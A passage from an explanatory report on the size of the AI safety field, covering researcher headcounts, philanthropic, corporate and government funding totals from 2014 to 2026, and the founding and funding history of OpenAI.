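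A keyword search alone returns many irrelevant papers. A search for "alignment", for instance, also finds research on matching words between two languages for translation. The language model can remove such papers, but the search still misses papers that contain none of the chosen terms, such as useful work on controlling learning systems that is described in the vocabulary of another subject. Roytburg and Miller also left out papers that had appeared only as preprints, and two of the largest conferences of 2025 had not yet published their proceedings.

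They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety terms, nearly nine times McAleese's total for the whole field. Of these, 8,401 had one paper in the data and 1,233 had two or more.

A count of authors doesn't measure how long each person worked. If four people each spend three months on a paper, they add four authors but only one year of full-time work. The list of authors is also cumulative, so a student who wrote a paper in 2020 and left research the next year is still on it in 2025. An FTE count for 2025 includes only the people working that year.

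Another 2,328 authors had at least two papers and matched a mixture of safety and ethics terms. Adding them to the 1,233 gives 3,561 people who published more than once and whose work touched on safety. This roughly matches the "few thousand" figure from 80,000 Hours and is probably the best published support for it. The support is still loose, because two papers in almost six years may be a small part of someone's work, and many governance staff never publish at these conferences.

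### Companies and China

Papers are a poor guide to the size of a company's safety team. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, but in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* OpenAI's researchers appear on 74 safety papers and Anthropic's on 51. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has had less time to publish, and both companies' paper totals include work led by people elsewhere. Staff numbers are better evidence where an employer gives them, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

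Counting papers is more useful for countries that the lists of organisations barely cover, and the largest gap in those lists is China. ETO counts 6,772 safety papers with a Chinese author between 2019 and 2024, or 12 percent of the total, compared with 2,588 from Germany. China's output grew by 365 percent over the period and America's by 66 percent, so China's share in 2024 was probably higher than its six-year average.

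Even so, China is less prominent in safety than in some other parts of AI. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, Chinese authors contributed to 19 percent of papers and American authors to 18 percent. China's safety figure may be too low, however. ETO has few Chinese-language publications, because Chinese policies have made them hard to obtain, and it leaves out papers with neither a title nor an abstract in English.

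China's total is more than half of America's, so a worldwide headcount with few Chinese groups must omit many people who meet ETO's definition. It is much less certain how many of them work on the catastrophic risks that concern McAleese, since the papers ETO counts also cover ordinary bias and reliability.

### The people who build AI

The United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, according to CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. CSET counts people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, and excludes those who only use AI tools in other jobs. Earlier estimates that combined these groups were much higher, so the definition affects counts of AI development workers as well as counts of safety researchers.

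The 519,000 American developers outnumber the 1,100 safety FTEs by about 470 to one, or by about 170 to one if the safety field has 3,000 people. Both ratios understate the imbalance, because they compare American developers with safety researchers worldwide. But most of the 519,000 have little to do with the most dangerous systems. The figure would include a bank employee who trains a model to detect fraud, as well as some safety researchers. A closer comparison is Olson's rough estimate that about one in 30 employees across four frontier AI companies works on safety.

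| Who or what is counted | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | About 400 | 2022 | Hilton |
| FTEs at listed safety and governance organisations | About 1,100 | September 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| People focused on the most important risks from very advanced AI | A few thousand | 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Authors of safety papers only, at twelve conferences | 9,634 (1,233 with two or more papers) | 2020–2025 | Roytburg and Miller |
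| Papers on AI safety, broadly defined | About 56,000 | 2019–2024 | Calculated from ETO |
| AI development workers in the United States | About 519,000 | March 2026 | CSET |

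## Adding up the money given each year

Private donors committed roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, and they expect to commit about $1.85 billion in 2026. The earliest annual total, for 2014, is $1.75 million. Grants are easier to count than researchers because most large funders publish lists of their grants. But the totals for different years follow different counting rules, and these differences account for some of the apparent growth.

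### Counting money when researchers spend it

Seb Farquhar compiled early annual totals for *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) by adding up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. The totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Almost all of the 2014 money funded work at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute alone had a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had in 2014.

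Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, but universities can take months to pass grants on to researchers. He therefore assumed that recipients spent none of the money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. His total for 2016 includes $370,000 of every $1 million awarded, whereas a list of grants by award date would put the whole $1 million in 2015.

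For companies, he estimated how much time individual researchers spent on safety and multiplied it by $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. This makes the growth look faster than it was, because several researchers had moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By his estimate, someone who left a poorly funded nonprofit job for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, even if they did the same research.

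His forecast for 2017 was rough. He had not asked the new research centres how quickly they could hire, and he left out the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants and a centre Yoshua Bengio was planning. He also counted rationality training as part of the field, and thought one organisation offering it might account for more than a tenth of that year's spending.

### Counting money when donors promise it

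For later totals, the compiler takes each funder's list of grants, picks out those for AI safety and adds them up by year. McAleese, who also made the headcount of 1,100, used this method to get a total of $111.2 million for 2024.

| Source of money in McAleese's total for 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million |
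| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund, run by AI companies | $3 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |

The National Science Foundation is a government agency, so leaving it out gives a private total of about $101 million. The split between private and government money is not exact, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the agency planned to spend on its safety programme over 2023 and 2024.

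The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals, got about 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. McAleese avoided counting that money twice by leaving out Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund.

Anyone adding up the grants must also decide which ones are for safety. McAleese included about two thirds of the $19.9 million he found for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A reader of his post projected a total of $189 million for the same year, mostly because the reader also counted $20 million for a British government taskforce and $30 million for the AI companies' own teams. The reader also expected the Future of Life Institute to give $30 million instead of $5 million. Without the taskforce and the companies, and with McAleese's lower figure for the institute, the projection falls to $114 million, which is close to McAleese's total because the remaining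 differences almost cancel.

Most grant lists record commitments. Open Philanthropy's giving therefore seems to jump from year to year, even if its grantees spend steadily, because of large commitments such as the $11 million over five years it promised the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Some promised money never arrives. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The fund closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese left out its grants from August onwards because many recipients had to return the money, and warned that the total might still be too high.

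### The $104 million gap for 2024

McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy is $63.6 million, but the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. The difference of $104 million is nearly as large as McAleese's total for the entire field.

Part of the difference is money from other donors. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy advised on but Good Ventures did not pay for. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If their share was the same for AI safety, the omitted grants total about $25 million. Removing the grants to the Long-Term Future Fund may account for another $3 million, the amount the fund received from Open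 Philanthropy in 2023.

That leaves about $76 million, most of which is probably fieldbuilding. Berger says that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, so the other $118 million of the foundation's $168 million must have gone to security and fieldbuilding. A separate team, which builds capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks in general, paid for much of the training, career advice and mentoring. Somebody who selects grants labelled as AI safety would miss many of that team's grants. McAleese's figure may also include some grants that the foundation's leaves out, because McAleese counted research on AI trends and policy, while the foundation's description of its total doesn't mention governance.

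Late publication must explain some of the rest. McAleese finished his count in January 2025, and funders often add grants to their databases months after making them. Some grants never appear there at all. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but the fund's own payout records show 823 worth $35.5 million, according to Manifund.

Multi-year grants cannot explain the gap, since both figures count each grant in full in the year it was committed. The foundation has not published a breakdown of its $168 million, so any split of the gap between fieldbuilding and late publication is a guess. The $168 million figure is better for measuring growth because the foundation has published sums for the same categories in 2025 and 2026.

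McAleese's entry for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar problem, because he probably saw only some of its 2024 grants. He took his $13.2 million from a total about half the $41 million listed on the fund's website for that year. He also had no entry for Longview Philanthropy, which probably directed just under $30 million in 2024. It directed a little over $60 million in 2025, which it described as more than double the year before.

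These three corrections give a private total for 2024 of about $263 million:

- McAleese's private total without Open Philanthropy: $37.6 million
- Coefficient Giving's own sum: $168 million
- The difference between $41 million and $13.2 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund: $27.8 million
- Longview Philanthropy: about $30 million

The result is still rough and includes some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to other causes, but it is more comparable with the totals for later years.

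Coefficient Giving estimated in October 2025 that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an even larger total for AI safety and security, of $450 million to $750 million. Other donors would then have given at least $280 million on top of the foundation's $168 million, and no list of funders accounts for that much. If the total were $263 million, climate philanthropy would be 34 to 57 times as large. The foundation may have used a broader definition of safety, or its ratio may be too low.

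### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The amounts in Manifund's funder bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025. Its figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, is higher than the foundation's own figure of $351 million, whereas in 2024 it was lower. The bulletin combines the foundation's AI fund, which made $324 million of grants, with its fund for global catastrophic risks, which made $85 million, and some of the second fund's grants were probably for risks other than AI. Both figures could still change. In the two weeks to October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because the foundation had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

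With the foundation's own figure, the total for 2025 is $508 million. The adjusted total for the year before is $263 million, so donations appear to have roughly doubled. Coefficient Giving's own commitments grew by a similar proportion, from $168 million to $351 million. Comparing the unadjusted figures, the bulletin's $566 million and McAleese's $111.2 million, would instead suggest a fivefold increase.

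A stricter definition of AI safety makes the 2025 total much smaller. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models future donations from a 2025 baseline of $220 million for "strict" AI safety. This is less than Coefficient Giving's commitments alone, so it must leave out a large part of what that foundation counts. The definition matters for smaller funders too. Based on recipients' websites, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million to AI, or about $29.5 million. The bulletin counts all of it.

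For 2026, the bulletin's estimates come to about $1.85 billion:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
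| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

The largest entry is well supported, because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The public lists did not show this. In mid-October they had 88 grants for 2026, worth $287 million in total. They were missing three large grants, together worth more than $240 million, that the foundation had already announced.

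The other large estimates are much weaker. Manifund based its $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November, and the programme behind them also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. The $100 million estimate for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is the most it plans to give across all its areas, which include animal welfare.

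In an earlier version of the bulletin, Manifund expected Longview to move $350 million in 2026, because the amount on its website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months. Manifund later switched to $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. The $150 million difference is larger than McAleese's total for all of 2024. The bulletin's total hardly changed, because new entries such as Astralis made up for the reduction, so a stable total is poor evidence that the estimates behind it are right.

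The bulletin also counts multi-year commitments in two different ways. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund. Manifund spread this over the period and entered about $10 million for 2026. But it counts Coefficient Giving's grants in full in the year of the commitment, even when they last three years. If it counted Beckers's commitment the same way, the $10 million entry would be about five times as large.

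Double counting makes little difference by comparison. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and that money appears under both names. Even if every dollar expected from BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the new pooled grant round Lightcone Commons were also counted elsewhere, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only 3.5 percent.

The table omits other funding. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing time for work on the safety and security of AI agents, and valued it at $250 million over five years. That would add $50 million a year, though the cost to NVIDIA may be well below the stated value. Grant totals also leave out election spending, which AI safety donors began on a large scale in 2026, as Curi reported in *AI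 safety money floods into political races* (2026).

### The series and its breaks

The totals belong to three groups, and growth rates calculated across the breaks between them are unreliable.

| Year | Total | What it counts | Coefficient Giving's share of private giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations (Farquhar) | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same | |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same | |
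| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, forecast | |
| **Break** | | **From money spent to grants promised** | |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | Grants in public lists (McAleese) | 63% |
| **Break** | | **More funders and a broader definition** | |
| 2024 | About $263 million | McAleese's total with the corrections above | 64% |
| 2025 | $508 million to $566 million | Grants and estimates (Manifund) | 69% to 72% |
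| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Mostly expected commitments (Manifund) | 54% |

Coefficient Giving's share seems to fall in 2026 even though its commitments nearly triple. One reason is the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation. Another is that Astralis has an entry for 2026 but not for 2025, although it made grants in both years, so the fall is probably smaller than it looks.

The foundation's share also differs from that of Moskovitz and Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz, however, also gives to the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

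AI safety received about a third of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. That share should rise to about half in 2026, based on Smith's report that the foundation is on track to give $2 billion across all causes.

The amount that reaches researchers is growing more slowly than the commitments. If Coefficient Giving paid each year's commitments in three equal annual instalments, starting at once, its payments in 2026 would be a third of the total committed in 2024 ($168 million), 2025 ($351 million) and 2026 ($1 billion), or about $506 million. With two instalments, they would be about $676 million. The foundation doesn't publish the average length of its grants, but several of the largest in 2026 last two or three years, so it has probably paid out much less than $1 billion.

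### Trace

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database of AI safety grants that anyone can search or download. It covered $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November Manifund reported $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. Some of the increase came from new giving and some from older grants that Manifund had newly found, so the increase is a poor measure of how much annual giving grew.

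Trace provides a rough check on the annual totals. McAleese's figures for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund add up to about $430 million through 2023. Adding $263 million for 2024, $508 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026 gives a little over $3 billion, about 13 percent less than Trace's total. Some difference is expected because Trace includes grants from Britain's AI Security Institute and many smaller donors, while the annual totals include money that funders had not committed by November.

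The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Trace takes much of its data from the same funders' websites. Manifund warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause-area labels and that some may be wrong. Where a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund enters its best guess. Trace lists $47 million in total for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but individual grants account for only 9 percent of it. Trace is most useful for finding out who funded a particular organisation, and much less useful for measuring a year's giving to within $50 million.

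### What AI companies spend on safety

Company spending doesn't appear in grant lists, so McAleese estimated it from staff numbers. He multiplied the size of each safety team by the median salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. A team of 20 on $200,000 each would cost $8 million a year. His estimate for around 2023 was about $32 million a year across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

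McAleese chose to multiply wages by two after looking at the accounts of two nonprofits. Total costs were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. The higher ratio would raise the estimate to about $53 million. Even that is probably too low for companies that train the largest models, which McAleese suspected spent far more on computing than nonprofits did.

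The same method gives higher results with newer headcounts. McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who would cost about $45 million at his earlier rates. The 373 safety staff that Olson estimates work at four companies would cost about $224 million at $600,000 each. Pay has probably risen since McAleese chose those rates, so both figures may be low.

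Computing time may now matter more than salaries. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This excludes computing that serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's computing among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. Safety's share of that total must be smaller than its share of research alone.

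Converting the 6 percent into dollars requires knowing how much the research computing costs. Each $1 billion spent on it per year would include $60 million for safety, almost twice McAleese's estimate for four companies. If it costs $5 billion a year, safety would get $300 million, not far below Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025. At or near that cost, leading companies may spend as much on safety as all private donors did until recently.

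However, the estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Some of that work may also make its products more reliable, which would give the company a commercial reason to pay for it anyway. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Their reports would be better evidence, especially if other companies published the same measure.

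### Government programmes

Government programmes devoted to AI safety are much smaller than private giving. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about $86 million a year at $1.30 to the pound. That is about a third of the adjusted total for private donors in 2024 and less than a twentieth of the total in 2026. The institute's Alignment Project has £27 million (about $35 million), but that is the whole fund, with no fixed amount for each year. It also includes private donations, so adding it to the private total would count some money twice.

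American government programmes have been modest. The National Science Foundation provided $10 million a year for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, about 1 percent of its computer science budget. Ten projects under its newer AI Forge programme, which it runs with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would cost about $15 million.

The European AI Office is harder to include because only part of its work is on safety. The 50 people on McAleese's list would cost about $10 million a year at $200,000 each. With the British institute, the whole Alignment Project and ten AI Forge projects, the total is roughly $146 million. If the true figure were twice that, private donors would still be committing more than six times as much in 2026.

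This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of safety. Universities and governments pay for many of the tens of thousands of papers that meet ETO's broader definition, and by that standard public spending could well exceed private giving. McAleese's best guess was that academic funding for AI safety from outside the usual donors came to $1 million in an ordinary year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The upper end is as large as his figure for Open Philanthropy in 2024.

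### Spending on building AI

These sums are small compared with the cost of developing AI. Companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, according to Berger and Oehlsen, who cite a forecast of $1 trillion by 2027. The 2024 spending was about 760 times the adjusted total for private safety funding that year.

By 2026 a single company planned to spend more than the whole industry had spent two years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the papers Anthropic filed before its planned share sale, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 430 times what private donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. Both figures include payments spread over several years, though Anthropic's commitments may run for longer, and much of the computing will serve its customers. The $131 billion Anthropic had in hand would cover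 private safety giving at its 2026 level for about 70 years.

Safety research doesn't need to match these sums, because a large part of its cost is salaries and much of it uses models that companies have already trained. But a small share of a company's budget would be enough to exceed all private giving. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of its $800 billion on safety, it would spend $8 billion, more than four times what all the donors in the bulletin together expect to commit in 2026.

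## Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. The money paid mainly for a few dozen small projects. By December 2015 he had also agreed to fund OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory that he co-chaired with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, and in 2024 Musk sued it over what it had done with his donations.

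### The 2015 research grants

Musk gave the $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had just held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. This agreement among prominent researchers persuaded Musk to give, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

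The institute offered $6 million of the gift in an open competition, and nearly 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the first-round applications, and in late June a panel chose the winners from the finalists' second-round proposals. The institute funded 37 projects, about one in eight. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the foundation followed the competition closely and concluded that there wasn't enough money to fund all the good proposals, so it added $1,186,000, bringing the total to about $7 million.

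Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The other 36 teams shared roughly $5.7 million. If every project ran for the full three years, that averages about $50,000 a year per team, enough to pay for a doctoral student or part of a professor's time but not a laboratory.

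Three of the projects aimed to make AI systems infer what people want from their behavior. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting systems to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University studied how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen and act cautiously in them. Other teams studied AI's economic effects and human control over autonomous weapons.

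Musk required the institute to pay out his money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. All the projects started at about the same time, and a one-year project used money only from the first year. If the panel funded many short projects, it would run out of money for the first year and have some left over for the other two. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction and could cover the first-year shortfall, and many applicants also agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

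The institute also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15 percent, well below what many American universities charge. It told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets and long application made the competition less attractive and may have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw. It suspected this was partly why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

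Farquhar concluded in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that the grants set off growth in small technical projects in 2016. His figures suggest that they accounted for most of the whole field's growth that year. He assumed that grantees spent 37 percent of their money in 2016. If he counted the full $7.2 million, that comes to $2.7 million, about four fifths of the field's increase. This share is partly a result of his assumption about when the money was spent, which he did not measure. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the grantees would have found money elsewhere. Farquhar warned that funding could drop sharply when this round of grants ended in 2018, though the institute had just announced a second round and the MIT Media Lab had announced a $27 million centre whose plans were still unclear.

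Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a Carrier Management story (2015) that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first investment in the wisdom to manage it. Five months later, Musk was backing OpenAI, a laboratory that intended both to make AI more intelligent and to manage it wisely.

### Altman's proposal

Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk's lawyers later filed the emails in court.

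Musk had his own reasons to worry about Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring whether AI wiped out humans, and that OpenAI existed because of that remark. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom, add that Musk described Altman as little known at the time but in agreement with him on safety. Musk was trying to win a lawsuit when he testified, but emails from the period support him. In 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

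In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. He wanted to start with seven to ten researchers and build the first general AI, with safety as a basic requirement. Five people would decide how to use the technology, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money was starting to reach the field through Open Philanthropy. The researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, according to techyes' summary of the trial exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). Altman also suggested that Musk visit about once a month, or at least support the laboratory publicly to help it recruit. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

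Altman chose shares in Y Combinator because their value would not depend on what the researchers built. Someone who found a dangerous flaw in a system would lose no money by delaying the system. By November Musk was less sure, and wrote that the shares confused people's incentives and that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. He had raised the idea of a company before OpenAI opened, which later hurt his case.

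OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no need to make money for investors. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever left Google to direct the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Safety was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, but few of its researchers worked on it at first. Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 people working on safety, compared with three or four at DeepMind.

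### The $1 billion pledge and the money received

OpenAI said at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion. It named as backers Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business, the Indian technology company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. It expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

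Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In November 2015, Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

OpenAI published some of these emails in March 2024, along with a short account of what it had received.

| | Amount |
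|---|---|
| Announced commitments, December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Received from Musk, according to OpenAI | Less than $45 million |
| Received from Musk, according to his case at trial | $38 million |
| Received from all other donors, according to OpenAI | More than $90 million |

The nonprofit therefore received roughly $130 million, about 13% of the amount announced. Musk has repeatedly lowered his estimate of his share. In 2023 he wrote that he had given about $100 million, but a couple of months later he said in an interview that it was about $50 million. When he sued in 2024, he put it at $44 million. The $38 million he used at trial is the best figure, because his lawyers had to support it with evidence and OpenAI had reason to challenge it if it was too high.

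OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk never delivered the $1 billion he had promised, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The pledge is better understood as a way to attract researchers than as a budget. Musk's offer to cover the shortfall would have cost him about $900 million if taken literally, but he made it in a short email about how to announce the project, and OpenAI had said publicly that it didn't expect to need most of the money soon.

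Altman contributed mainly by organising the project. He proposed the laboratory, brought in Musk, designed the first plans for pay and governance, and served as co-chair until he became chief executive in 2019. OpenAI named him as a donor in 2015, but its account of the money gives a separate figure only for Musk. Any gift from Altman must be part of the roughly $90 million from other donors, at least $30 million of which came from Open Philanthropy.

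### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million was almost as much as Musk gave in total and about four times what the whole 2015 competition awarded. OpenAI supposedly had $1 billion in backing already, so Open Philanthropy needed a reason to give other than OpenAI being short of money.

Open Philanthropy's published explanation said that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant depended on a partnership with OpenAI, which would bring most of the benefit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who had personal ties to people at OpenAI, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI could become one of the most important organisations in AI, and wanted some influence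 there before it did. It also hoped to learn more about how AI research worked.

Open Philanthropy correctly predicted OpenAI's importance when OpenAI was a small laboratory with no product, but its influence on the company is harder to demonstrate. Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021, while OpenAI took investors and released its first large language models. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but by then the company depended on staff and investors they did not control.

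### How a charity came to control a company

OpenAI's founders had expected their main expense to be people. In 2016 OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million, although he said he had turned down offers several times as large. But in 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, and its researchers were finding that AI systems improved when trained with more computing power. DeepMind's expenses that year were $442 million, more than three times what OpenAI's nonprofit ever received from all its donors.

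The founders agreed in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, more than they could raise in donations. They discussed setting up a company but could not agree on who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the first board and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could give one person absolute control over the technology. Musk answered that they should start something on their own or keep OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop giving money until they committed themselves, because otherwise he was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

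Musk stopped his regular donations, and Hoffman helped cover salaries. In early 2018 Musk backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for computing. The others refused, and he left the board in February. The public explanation was that Tesla's work on AI might create a conflict of interest. That December he warned his former colleagues by email that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

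OpenAI created its company in March 2019. Investors and employees could own stakes in it and earn a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no legal duty to make money for the investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about seven times what donors had given in more than three years, and later committed more than another $10 billion.

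The new structure also reversed an important part of Altman's initial 2015 proposal, which was to pay researchers in shares whose value did not depend on their own work. From 2019 they held stakes in OpenAI itself and could become rich if its products succeeded. A limit of 100 times the original investment would affect their incentives only after they had made an enormous profit.

As OpenAI grew, investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on returns. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025), OpenAI began converting to a more conventional company in late 2024 and hoped the process would be fairly straightforward. Musk went to court to block the change and offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. Former employees and leaders of other nonprofits asked regulators to stop the conversion. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped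 its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a type of business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The plan removed the limit on investors' returns, so the nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above that limit for about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit will receive much less under this arrangement if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders once imagined, but more if profits are large and still fall well short of that level.

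OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what donors had given the nonprofit. The stake has since fallen to 22.5 percent, but the foundation is still rich enough to have become a large funder itself. OpenAI can reasonably say that the donations made its charity far wealthier than any fundraising campaign could have. Musk complained that the donations had also made several people wealthy, and that the charity had lost its purpose.

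### Musk's lawsuit

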